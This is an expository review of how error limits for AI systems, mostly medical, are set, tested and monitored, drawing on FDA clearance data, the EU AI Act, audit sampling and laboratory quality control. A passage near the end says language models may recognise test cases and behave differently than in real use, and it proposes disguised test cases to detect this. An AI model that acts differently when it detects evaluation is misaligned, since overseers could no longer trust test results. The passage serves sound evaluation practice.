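In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It decides without a doctor whether the patient should see an eye specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial behind the authorisation the same year. Staff at ten primary care sites photographed the eyes of 900 people with diabetes, and a specialist reading centre supplied the correct answers from more detailed images. The goals were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. The system reached a sensitivity of 87.2%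 and a specificity of 90.7%, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity started at 81.8%, so its true sensitivity could be below the goal.

The goals were absolute, so the system did not have to outperform anyone. Under the Milan consensus, such goals count as outcome-based only if they can be linked to what happens to patients. The trial's figures make a rough link possible. About 24% of the people in the analysis had the disease, so among 1,000 similar patients, a system that exactly met both goals would miss 36 of 240 cases and refer 133 people without the disease to a specialist.

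If people would otherwise get no eye examination, the system finds 204 cases and causes 133 unnecessary visits, a trade-off almost anyone would accept. If all 1,000 people would otherwise see a specialist who misses nothing, the system avoids 627 unnecessary visits but misses 36 cases, or one for every 17 visits avoided. People who consider a missed case more than 17 times as bad as an unnecessary visit should prefer to send everyone to a specialist, provided there are enough specialists. The same two goals can therefore be too lenient where specialists are available and stricter than necessary where people would otherwise go unexamined.

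In 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a target product profile, a description of what a new product should achieve, for tuberculosis tests used to decide who needs a more expensive confirmatory test. Experts at a WHO meeting agreed on a minimum sensitivity of 90% and a minimum specificity of 70%, with 95% and 80% as the optimum. Researchers have since used the profile to judge software that reads chest X-rays.

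Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have tuberculosis. A system that just meets the minimum accuracy threshold misses 5 of them and saves 665 healthy people a confirmatory test, or 133 tests per missed case. If only 10 in 1,000 have the disease, it misses 1 and saves 693 tests. A country with few confirmatory tests might accept one missed case for every 133 tests saved, while a richer country might not accept one even for 693.

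WHO's thresholds are the closest to an outcome-based limit because they follow from the test's role in patient care, but they also depend on what experts considered acceptable. Publishing both a minimum and an optimum usefully separates what a product must do from what developers should aim for.

### Similarity to an earlier device

Most medical AI in the United States never had to meet a published goal of this kind. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023, 96.7% of them through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. According to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, this route does not require the manufacturer to test the device prospectively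 on people.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for clinical evidence behind every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They followed links to trial registrations in the FDA's summaries and searched the medical literature for results. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered trial. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of these trials, a process measure such as efficiency in three, and something that directly affects patients, such as death or serious illness, in three. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the registered trials.

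The search may have missed trials that independent researchers ran after a device was cleared. The figure of three is also less alarming given that direct outcome trials are almost as rare for laboratory tests, and that nobody could run a large enough trial for each of 1,357 devices.

The public often can't see the evidence needed for an indirect estimate either, which is a more serious problem. The FDA's summaries described a study for only about half of the 691 devices in the earlier review, and gave patients' demographic characteristics for fewer than 5%. The median sample size, where reported, was 300. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of the devices it examined had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to an earlier device. A hospital can calculate expected harm without an outcome trial, but it needs to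 know the system's sensitivity and specificity in patients like its own.

This route most resembles a state-of-the-art limit, since the threshold is the performance of something already in use. But the Milan model bases that limit on the best current methods or a stated share of them, whereas a manufacturer can compare its device with an old one that had weak evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that this can pass gaps in evidence from one generation of devices to the next. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that measures deposits in the heart's arteries, notes that clearance also does not show that two current products agree with each other. Laboratories had the same difficulty with parathyroid hormone tests.

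The comparison is still a reasonable choice for some products. If an update changes only how fast a program runs, or a new tool makes the same simple measurement as ten others, a large trial would delay it and give doctors little useful information. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA has monitoring data it doesn't publish, so a lack of public evidence does not prove that its oversight failed. They cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% had a recall, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. But recalls happen only when somebody notices a fault, so a system that misses slightly too many cancers may never be recalled.

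### "Appropriate" accuracy in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers medicine, education, policing and public services, among other fields. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it for as long as they are in use, but it gives no figure. In most cases the provider, usually the company that developed the system, decides what is appropriate and assesses its own compliance.

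"Accuracy" here means how well the system does the job it was designed for, not just the percentage of correct answers. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, providers choose which performance measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test the system on, and what level counts as good enough.

The first two choices can change which system looks best. The table compares three invented systems on 10,000 people, of whom 100 have melanoma. The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and runs from 0 to 1.

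| System | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 |
| Cautious | 90 | 300 | 96.9% | 0.37 |
| Selective | 60 | 20 | 99.4% | 0.67 |

A system that flags nobody has higher accuracy than the cautious system. The selective system scores higher than the cautious one on both accuracy and F1, although it misses 40 melanomas and the cautious system misses 10. The cautious system does less harm if a missed melanoma is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm. A provider that reported only the F1 score would be deciding how to weigh missed melanomas against false alarms without saying so.

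The test data can hide errors too. Developers usually try to include the right proportions of men and women, age groups and skin types, but getting every combination right is much harder. The figures may therefore be unreliable for older women with dark skin, for example, even if each category looks well represented. If a test set contains five melanomas from that group, one more miss lowers the measured sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

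The Act requires providers to document their accuracy measures, explain why these suit the system, and report accuracy for the people or groups on whom they intend to use it. The Milan consensus calls for much the same. However, the Act does not specify how to derive the error limit. Its preamble refers to the state of the art, while the Act as a whole refers to risks, so a provider could defend a limit based on either the state of the art or outcomes.

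European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the details. Companies that follow an official standard are legally presumed to comply. The standard for accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still being drafted in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select, measure and document performance, but to leave the acceptable error rate to providers and eventually to the authorities. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

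### Examining AI as if it were a doctor

Setting a fixed goal is even harder for generative AI, because it writes its own answers and users can ask it almost anything. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, suggests borrowing from the way doctors qualify. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not propose a policy change.

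The FDA's discussion paper first sorts systems by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, lists advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low risk. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer does not lower the risk.

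The system would then sit the equivalent of a board exam. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) lists the exam's subjects as clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and performance across different populations. Testers would check, for example, whether the system recognises an emergency and whether it sends too many people to hospital. The system would then go through "clinical confirmation" with real or realistic patients. Depending on the risk, this could mean running it on old records, letting it work in the background while doctors ignore its answers, or doing a full prospective study.

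For the pass mark, the FDA suggests comparing the system with either a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". Both are state-of-the-art limits, but they can differ widely. In the earlier example of three readers with independent errors, an AI could make 28 errors per 1,000 cases if it had to match their majority, and 100 if it had to match the median reader. The FDA also raises the questions of whether to use generalists or specialists for the comparison, and whether to test the AI alone or together with a clinician.

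Comments on the paper focus on what it leaves out. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that manufacturers are supposed to set their acceptance criteria in advance, but the paper does not discuss how to work out the requirements behind those criteria. Lenz thinks the paper should arguably have addressed this before discussing risk and testing. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that the paper does not say how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring. Both criticisms seem right. An exam with ten carefully chosen subjects still needs a pass mark, and the median clinician's performance can serve as one only where someone has measured how clinicians do on the same tasks.

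In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce prefers tests of specific tasks to any general finding of "competency", which might suggest that a system has humanlike ability. Testing tasks separately also makes sense for error limits, because a system that is excellent at explaining test results but poor at noticing emergencies could have a respectable average accuracy while putting patients with chest pain at risk.

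Companies can already bring generative AI to market through the FDA's older 510(k) route. According to Innolitics, a product called UpDoc was cleared this way in December 2025. Its language model handles the conversation with the patient, but decisions follow a fixed protocol. This design avoids much of the difficulty of testing generative AI, because testers can check a fixed protocol in the ordinary way.

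### Round numbers

Developers with no regulator's goal or earlier device to match often choose a convenient number. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers a set of such numbers for AI that supports decisions in medicine and elsewhere. Its software tests a system before use and reports pass, fail or inconclusive.

One test changes how a patient's data are recorded without changing the facts, for instance by switching units, and counts how often the system's decision changes. By default, the decision may change for at most 5% of patients. Another test compares how well the system ranks patients by risk in different groups. It uses the AUC, the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The highest and lowest group AUCs may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

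Bellibatlu and colleagues describe their 5% default as a common tolerance for decision errors in research on clinical prediction, and call it "a sensible starting threshold". They also say that none of their defaults are strictly derived, and that users should recalibrate them for each purpose. The 5% limit therefore doesn't follow from any of the Milan models and is more like Tonks's rule of thumb.

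The choice of limit can decide whether a system passes. When Bellibatlu and colleagues varied the limit for changed decisions, the same system failed at 5% and passed at 7.5%. A 5% limit allows 50 changed decisions among 1,000 patients, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the decisions are. It may hardly matter if the system only suggests who should get a reminder to book a check-up, but it would be alarming if the system chose who got a drug that can cause bleeding in the brain.

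One of the defaults could penalise good predictions. It requires that no more than 10% of patients change category when the cut-off moves anywhere between 10% and 90%. If the normal cut-off is 50%, a system can pass only if it gives at least 80% of patients a risk below 10% or above 90%. A system that correctly gives many patients a risk of 30% or 40% would fail. For prostate biopsies, such intermediate risks allowed patients with different values to make different choices.

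Despite these weaknesses, tests with arbitrary limits can find large problems. In records of diabetic patients from 130 US hospitals, a system easily passed the test of changed data, with 0.04% of decisions changing, but its AUC differed by 26 percentage points between groups. That gap exceeds any plausible limit, so it matters little whether the default is 5 points or 8. An arbitrary limit causes trouble mainly when a system's result is close to it, and someone should then work out what effects the errors would have.

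### Sending the hard cases to people

An organisation can also let an AI system decide only the cases where the system's confidence is high, and give the rest to a professional. The error limit then applies to the cases the system decides.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, built a system called Decision2Care that gives a probability for every option at each step. They tested it on the records of 546 emergency admissions with 12 diseases. Its overall accuracy was 86.5%, but in the 49.3% of admissions where it was most confident, accuracy was 98.5%. These figures also imply how it did on the others:

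| Admissions | Number | Wrong diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 269 | 4 | 98.5% |
| The rest | 277 | about 70 | about 75% |
| All | 546 | about 74 | 86.5% |

If the result held up in new patients, a hospital with a 2% error limit could let the system work alone in diagnosing the half of admissions it is most confident about, but not all admissions. The confidence cut-off is a way to meet a limit, but the hospital still has to set that limit on some other basis.

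Whether handing over the remaining cases helps depends on who receives them. In an earlier study of admissions from much the same collection, four physicians diagnosed 77.6% correctly. If physicians did equally well on the cases Decision2Care handed over, the combined accuracy would be about 88%, only slightly better than the system alone. They would probably do worse, because many of those cases would be hard for physicians too. If their accuracy on those cases fell below about 75%, the handover would add errors. The hospital might do better to send the hard cases to another AI. The most accurate of the slower language-model systems that Bao and colleagues tested on the same admissions reached 91.7% overall.

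Confidence also varies with the disease. Decision2Care diagnosed 99.9% of appendicitis cases correctly but only 45.7% of pneumonia cases. Appendicitis made up more than a quarter of admissions, so it could account for much of the half of cases in which the system was confident and raise the average accuracy for that half. Testing the system against a separate error limit for each dangerous disease would show whether its confident diagnoses of the other diseases are also reliable.

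Decision2Care also applies a threshold to each test, ordering it when the estimated probability that the patient needs it is 50% or more. By the threshold formula, that cut-off is right only if leaving out a necessary test is exactly as bad as ordering an unnecessary one. This may be roughly true of some scans, but the cut-off should be much lower for a cheap blood test that can reveal a heart attack. Like any other cut-off, 50% contains a judgement about harm, though developers can easily treat it as neutral.

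### Legal work

Lawyers have rules on using AI, but hardly any numerical thresholds for its accuracy. *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis from July 2026, examines the rules and guidelines in New York, which has more resident lawyers than any other US state. Since June, judges there have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone who uses AI in a court filing to understand the tool's limitations and carefully review the result. By signing the filing, they certify that they did so. People who represent themselves have the same duty.

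The rule does not specify an acceptable error rate. It forbids fabricated cases in the finished filing, effectively a limit of zero for one kind of error, and relies on human review to meet that limit. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI is more flexible, allowing lawyers to check a tool's output less thoroughly if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on it. But the opinion sets no maximum error rate for that testing, so each lawyer has to decide what is acceptable.

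Published error rates are of limited use for setting thresholds. *From Process to Evidence* cites research in which general-purpose language models answered 58–82% of questions about case law incorrectly, and commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33%. The models tested date from around 2024, and newer ones are far more capable. The rates also count harmless slips the same as mistakes that lose the case, and don't measure how often a lawyer would notice the errors.

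*From Process to Evidence* proposes that computer scientists and lawyers agree on a list of legal tasks and measure errors in the same way for each. They should measure how often a tool fails, how serious the failure is, and how likely someone is to catch it. Limits could then be based on outcomes, and they would differ a great deal by task. Suppose a tool invents 5% of its citations and misses an important precedent in 5% of its research memos. A lawyer who looks up every citation might catch 95% of the inventions, leaving 0.25% of citations invented and undetected. The same lawyer would catch almost none of the missing precedents without repeating the research, so nearly all of those errors would remain. If the two errors did equal harm, the limit for missed precedents would need to be about 20 times lower than the limit for invented citations.

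New York's courts, in their policy for judges and staff, declare general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing, whatever their error rate. A ban is easy to understand, but it does not loosen as tools improve, so a court could keep rejecting a general-purpose system that had become more accurate than the approved alternatives.

Document review, in which lawyers search a large collection for material relevant to a lawsuit, has numerical targets. The collection is fixed, so people can estimate how many relevant documents it contains and what share the software has found. Lawyers call this share recall, which is the same as sensitivity. In Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation, a Virginia case from 2012, the defendants proposed using software with a recall of at least 75%, and argued that human reviewers would find only about 60% of the relevant documents. The judge allowed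 the software over the other side's objection.

A 75% recall target for legal document review is a state-of-the-art limit, with human reviewers as the benchmark. It seems sensible for a collection that nobody could read perfectly. But recall counts every relevant document equally, and the missing 25% might include the one email that proves fraud. A lawyer who knows the dispute could set a stricter target for documents from the most important people or weeks.

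### Fixed or flexible thresholds?

A single accuracy threshold is unlikely to suit all AI systems. The sensitivity the invented hospital AI needed depended on the harm ratio and the prevalence, so a national minimum of 90% would have allowed it into some clinics where it did more harm than the doctors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across all the uses the AI Act covers.

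Sharp boundaries also encourage people to aim for the side with lighter requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that if a small change in a device's description leads to much heavier requirements, manufacturers will base their designs on the category rather than the risk. It wants requirements to rise gradually with risk. Its members include device manufacturers, who would benefit from lighter requirements, but the argument holds regardless.

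A demanding threshold can also keep a useful system from patients while its developer collects evidence. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of the software and one group of patients. However, a fault can harm patients before monitoring reveals it. If a system is used on 100,000 patients a month and its error rate is one percentage point higher than expected, a fault that takes three months to find causes 3,000 additional errors.

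The main argument against flexible thresholds is that developers usually choose them, and developers want to sell their systems. A developer can pick a weak comparator or the measure on which its product does best, as with the F1 score. Hospitals then can't easily compare products, since each may have passed a different test. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Developers probably are best equipped to measure errors, but that does not entitle them to decide how many errors patients should accept.

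Regulators could let the error limit vary and still control how developers set it. Before testing, a developer would have to state who will use the system, what the system replaces, how common the problem is among the people it will see, and how many false alarms the developer treats as equal to one miss. A hospital that disagreed with any of these could recalculate the limit. This would extend an existing practice for medical devices, since the standard by Campbell and Astles already calls for acceptance criteria in advance.

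## Testing and monitoring whether a system stays within its limit

Suppose a hospital will accept an AI system only if it is wrong in at most 5% of cases. Staff test it on 60 cases and find two errors, a rate of 3.3%. This is weak evidence that the system meets the limit, because a system that is wrong 10% of the time would make two errors or fewer in about one such test out of 20.

### How many cases a test needs

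The hospital should use the upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. At 95% confidence, this bound is the true error rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would occur only 5% of the time. For two errors in 60 cases, it is about 10%. The system passes only if the bound is below the limit.

The bound is easiest to calculate when the system makes no errors. If its true error rate is *p*, its chance of getting *n* independent cases right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

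**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley published in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

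A 5% limit therefore requires 59 cases without an error, a 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.1% limit requires about 3,000. These are the smallest samples that can work, but they reject many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 1%, far inside a 5% limit, would still make at least one error in 59 cases 45% of the time. A test that allows a few errors is fairer to good systems but needs more cases:

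| Errors allowed | Cases for a 5% limit | Cases for a 1% limit | Cases for a 0.1% limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is a fifth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 913 | about 9,200 | 96% |

The hospital has to choose a row before the test and accept the result. If a system is wrong exactly 5% of the time, a developer who runs the 59-case test on ten fresh samples has a 39% chance of passing at least once. The cases must also be independent and resemble those the system will handle in use. Running 60 cases five times each does not provide 300 independent cases, because the system may make the same mistake each time a case is repeated.

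Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions when people use them in later calculations. Suppose doctors are wrong in 3% of cases and an AI system makes no errors in 60. If the hospital compares expected harms using the upper bound of 4.9% as the AI's error rate, it will choose the doctors over the AI. The best estimate of the AI's rate is much lower, at 1.6% if every rate seemed equally likely before the test, or 0.8% under another common starting assumption. Because such neutral assumptions can give different estimates, Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from what people already know about the risk.

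That is good advice for estimating harm. For approval, though, a bound based only on the test is safer, because much of the earlier knowledge about an AI system comes from the company selling it.

### Errors too rare for an ordinary test

An error that could kill someone may need a limit far below 0.1%. To support a claim that a system meets a limit of one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 ordinary cases without such an error. If an expert takes ten minutes to check each case, checking them all would take 50,000 hours.

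Testers need far fewer cases if they know where the error is likely to occur. Suppose a system that advises on prescriptions might overlook a dangerous drug combination that comes up in one visit in 1,000. If testers write 300 cases that contain the combination and the system handles them all correctly, its error rate in such cases is below about 1%, so this error should occur in fewer than one visit in 100,000. The calculation holds only if the written cases are as difficult as real ones.

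Tests of sensitivity have a similar problem. To show that sensitivity is above 95%, a hospital must test the system on at least 59 people with the disease, and the system must detect all of them. At a prevalence of 2%, finding that many people would take nearly 3,000 randomly chosen scans, so testers usually add extra cases of disease.

Targeted tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Evidence about other dangers has to come from using the system. If a hospital's system handles 100,000 cases a month, a one-in-100,000 error will happen about once a month, but the hospital will learn of it only if someone notices and reports it.

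### How auditors test a limit

Auditors already use this kind of test. A company may require a manager to approve every payment, and an auditor who wants to rely on that rule checks a sample of payments for missing approvals. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, calls the highest acceptable share of missing approvals the tolerable rate. It gives the example of a tolerable rate of 5% or less for an auditor who will rely heavily on the rule, and 10% or more for one who also has other evidence.

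The auditor then estimates the rate of missing approvals, because the sample must be larger if a few are expected. The auditor also decides how much sampling risk to accept, which is the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion from a check of every payment. Wrongly trusting the approvals can leave false accounts undetected, which is more serious than the extra work that mostly results from wrongly distrusting them.

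Auditors can look up the upper bound in a table, such as McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*. For a sample of 60 payments with no missing approvals, the bound is 4.9%, just under a tolerable rate of 5%. With one missing approval, it rises to 7.7% and the test fails. With one missing approval in a sample of 100, the bound is 4.7% and the test passes.

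Auditors differ in how strong they require evidence to be. Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed six large international firms for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015). The firms that gave figures usually plan for no deviations, and their choices of confidence and tolerable rate lead to samples of 22 to 59 items. Finding no deviations in a sample of 22 gives only 90% confidence that the deviation rate is no higher than 10%.

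Two of the firms may double the sample after finding a deviation, and accept the result if they find no more. With samples of 59 and a true deviation rate of 5%, this raises the risk of wrongly accepting from 4.8% to 5.6%, a small increase for a fairer test. Another firm rarely extends the sample because it expects to find more deviations.

Some auditing practices would improve tests of AI. In most circumstances, the PCAOB tells auditors to count an item they cannot check as a deviation. AI testers, by contrast, often leave out patients whose diagnosis never became clear, although these may be the hardest cases. Auditors also check every item for which they cannot accept any sampling risk and sample only the rest. A law firm could have a lawyer check every filing deadline an AI system calculates but only a sample of its document summaries.

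To find cancers that the AI missed, a hospital has to check scans that the AI passed as well as those it flagged. Similarly, an auditor looking for unrecorded bills has to search beyond the list of recorded bills.

Auditors choose the tolerable rate by professional judgement, since auditing does not supply one. They can accept a fairly high rate because a payment without a signature may still be correct.

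### Control samples and the sigma metric

A system's performance may change after testing. Medical laboratories expect this, since reagents age and parts wear out. Every day they measure control samples, whose values they already know, alongside the patients' samples. A typical rule is to stop reporting results and look for a fault if a control is more than 3 standard deviations from its usual value.

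Laboratories also measure samples from outside schemes without knowing the correct values. *Behind the scenes of EQA*, by Buchta, De la Salle and colleagues, explains that regulators consider both a laboratory's results and its response to them when judging whether it is fit to practise.

How well these checks protect patients depends on how much room a method has within its limit. Laboratories express this as the sigma metric:

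**sigma metric = (allowable total error − |bias|) ÷ standard deviation**

For a limit of 6%, a bias of 2% and an imprecision of 2%, the sigma metric is (6 − 2) ÷ 2 = 2. The nearer limit is two standard deviations from the method's average, so about 2.3% of results will be outside it. This method passes by the total error formula, with 5.3% against a limit of 6%, but if the bias grows by another 2 percentage points, the sigma metric falls to 1 and 16% of results exceed the limit. Each control result would have only about a 2% chance of setting off the alarm, because the change is just one standard deviation.

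A method with no bias and an imprecision of 1% has a sigma metric of 6. If it drifts by 3 percentage points, half the control results will set off the alarm, but only about 0.1% of patients' results will exceed the limit. The laboratory will probably find the fault before it affects many patients.

The formula applies directly to AI systems that measure something, such as the size of a tumour. For systems that assign categories, the equivalent is the gap between the usual error rate and the limit. A system that is usually wrong in 1% of cases can get much worse before it breaks a 5% limit, so staff have time to notice, but one that is usually wrong in 4.8% of cases would break the limit after only a slight decline.

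An AI system's error rate can change when its supplier replaces it with a new version, or when the hospital buys new scanners or begins to see different patients. ADLM, a US association for laboratory medicine, calls for AI monitoring similar to daily quality control and proficiency testing in *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that US and European rules already require manufacturers to set up real-world monitoring if they want to update a model without new approval. But according to *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of the field, the public bodies that call for monitoring give little or no guidance on which methods to use.

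### Rerunning fixed cases after an update

The closest equivalent to a control sample is a fixed set of cases with known answers, which the hospital runs through the AI after every update. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* proposes that, for quality assurance, manufacturers supply reference cases, expected results and tolerance limits for both installation and upgrades.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, show what such a comparison can reveal. They ran two versions of Transpara, a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, on 117,709 examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. These included 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 200 interval cancers. The table shows how many examinations of each kind got the top score:

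| Examinations | Old version | New version | Newly at 10 | No longer at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| Interval cancers | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

The update was an improvement on average. The totals for interval cancers barely changed, even though 47 of the 200 moved into or out of the top score. Only a comparison of the same cases can show this movement. In a programme like the Swedish trial's, where two radiologists read the examinations scored 10 and one reads the rest, 35 cancers would lose their second reader and 81 would gain one.

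Among the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled but who turned out not to have cancer, the update also increased the number given the top score from 774 to 963. Since radiologists may trust a high score, some of the additional top scores could lead to unnecessary recalls. Larsen and colleagues used old examinations, so they could not measure how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

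A fixed test set also can't reveal problems with new equipment, because its images come from the old equipment. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* compared how well models judged breast lesions from ultrasound measurements before and after an update to the ultrasound software. Two models improved, but a third model's AUC fell from 0.894 to 0.847 although the model was unchanged. A hospital therefore needs new test cases when it changes scanners.

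The most serious weakness of fixed cases is that they can leak into training. An AI model can memorise test cases if its developer trains it on them, even by accident, whereas a laboratory analyser can't memorise its control samples. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of new cases, but 40 of the 100 test cases were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will make about six errors in the test instead of ten. Carobene and colleagues warn that leakage can also happen less obviously, when developers create extra training data by slightly altering real cases. They want developers to keep these altered cases out of external validation.

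Repeated testing can have a similar effect without any training on the cases. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes how public health researchers in Moscow tested a commercial mammography program on 100 mammograms, half of them abnormal. To pass, a program needed an AUC of at least 0.81, the bottom of the confidence interval for radiologists. If a program failed, the researchers advised its developer to update it and take the test again. Over the project, this program's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.91 and its sensitivity from 62% to 85%.

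Much of this improvement is probably real, since the developer also received feedback from radiologists who used the program. But a developer who keeps adjusting a program until it passes the same 100 cases may partly be fitting it to those cases. The researchers have since made the set public, so future developers could train on it. They also compared the minimum with the observed AUC instead of a confidence bound. With only 100 cases, a program that passed with a score of 0.85 could have a true AUC of about 0.79.

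### Blind cases from an outside body

An outside body can reduce leakage by keeping its test cases secret and replacing them regularly. *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026), a policy brief also from ADLM, recommends creating external quality-assessment programmes for AI. Britain already has a suitable scheme for mammography, called PERFORMS, which sends difficult sets of mammograms to the people who read them for the national screening programme and grades their answers.

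*Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* summarises a study in which researchers tested two successive versions of a commercial AI program on 600 PERFORMS cases. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The new version had a sensitivity of 88.7% and a specificity of 88.2%, compared with 83.2% and 79.0% for human readers.

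The test gave a quick answer, whereas in normal screening it can take years to learn which women had cancer. But as with interchangeability, finding no significant difference doesn't establish that the update made nothing worse.

The scheme's scoring method also matters. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with 1,258 PERFORMS readers by lesion as well as by breast. If testers score only whole breasts, a program gets credit for flagging a breast with cancer even when it has marked a harmless spot and missed the tumour.

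A test can also change how human readers behave. PERFORMS sets contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and readers who know this may recall more women than usual. Their specificity was 79%, compared with 98.5% for Swedish radiologists in routine screening, though harder cases probably explain part of the gap. The test may therefore make the AI look better relative to human readers than it would in routine screening.

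*Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* treats AI as immune to this effect. That seems reasonable for a program that scores one image at a time, but not for large language models. They can often recognise a test from its wording or its unusually tidy facts, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. If they do, a low error rate on obvious test cases is poor evidence of the error rate with real patients or clients.

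Laboratories face a similar problem because staff can usually tell which samples come from an outside testing scheme. US rules require them to test those samples in the same way as patients' samples. Nobody can enforce such a rule on a language model, so testers should hide test cases among ordinary ones, in the same format and with the same kinds of details missing. They should also compare error rates on test and real cases. If experts find errors in 1% of 500 test cases and 4% of 500 real cases, either the test cases are too easy or the system behaves differently when it detects a test case.

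### Expert review of real cases

Reviewing real cases avoids both leakage and artificial test conditions, because the system has already handled them as ordinary work. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), Britain's Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to audit AI regularly, ideally against pathology results or the patient's eventual outcome, and to track how often radiologists disagree with the AI. Counting disagreements is easy and quickly reveals a change, but it can't expose errors that the AI and the radiologist share.

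In Moscow, Vasilev and colleagues had an expert review 20 random cases a month at first, and 80 a month from 2022. Even if the expert finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 14% with 20 cases and 3.7% with 80. A small monthly review can catch a serious breakdown, but the hospital has to combine several months of reviews to check a tight limit, and the system may change during that time.

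*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that hospitals can use to decide when to act. They work out how much their error count normally varies and investigate when it goes outside that range. Suppose an AI system handles 5,000 cases a month, with a usual error rate of 2% and a limit of 3%. Experts review 200 random cases a month and usually find about four errors. If the hospital investigates when they find ten or more, it will have a false alarm about once in ten years.

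If the error rate doubles to 4%, the chance of an alarm is only 28% a month, so the hospital will take three to four months on average to notice, and the system will make about 350 extra errors by then. If the hospital investigates at eight errors, it has a 55% chance each month of catching the change, but it will have a false alarm about every 20 months. For a dangerous task, the faster detection seems worth the false alarms.

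Overall checks can miss a problem in a small group. If a group makes up 10% of patients, a random sample of 200 includes only about 20 of them, and even if all 20 cases are correct, the upper bound on the group's error rate is again 14%. To check a 5% limit for this group, the hospital should sample at least 59 cases from it. It should report the result separately, because adding these cases to the main sample would give the group too much weight.

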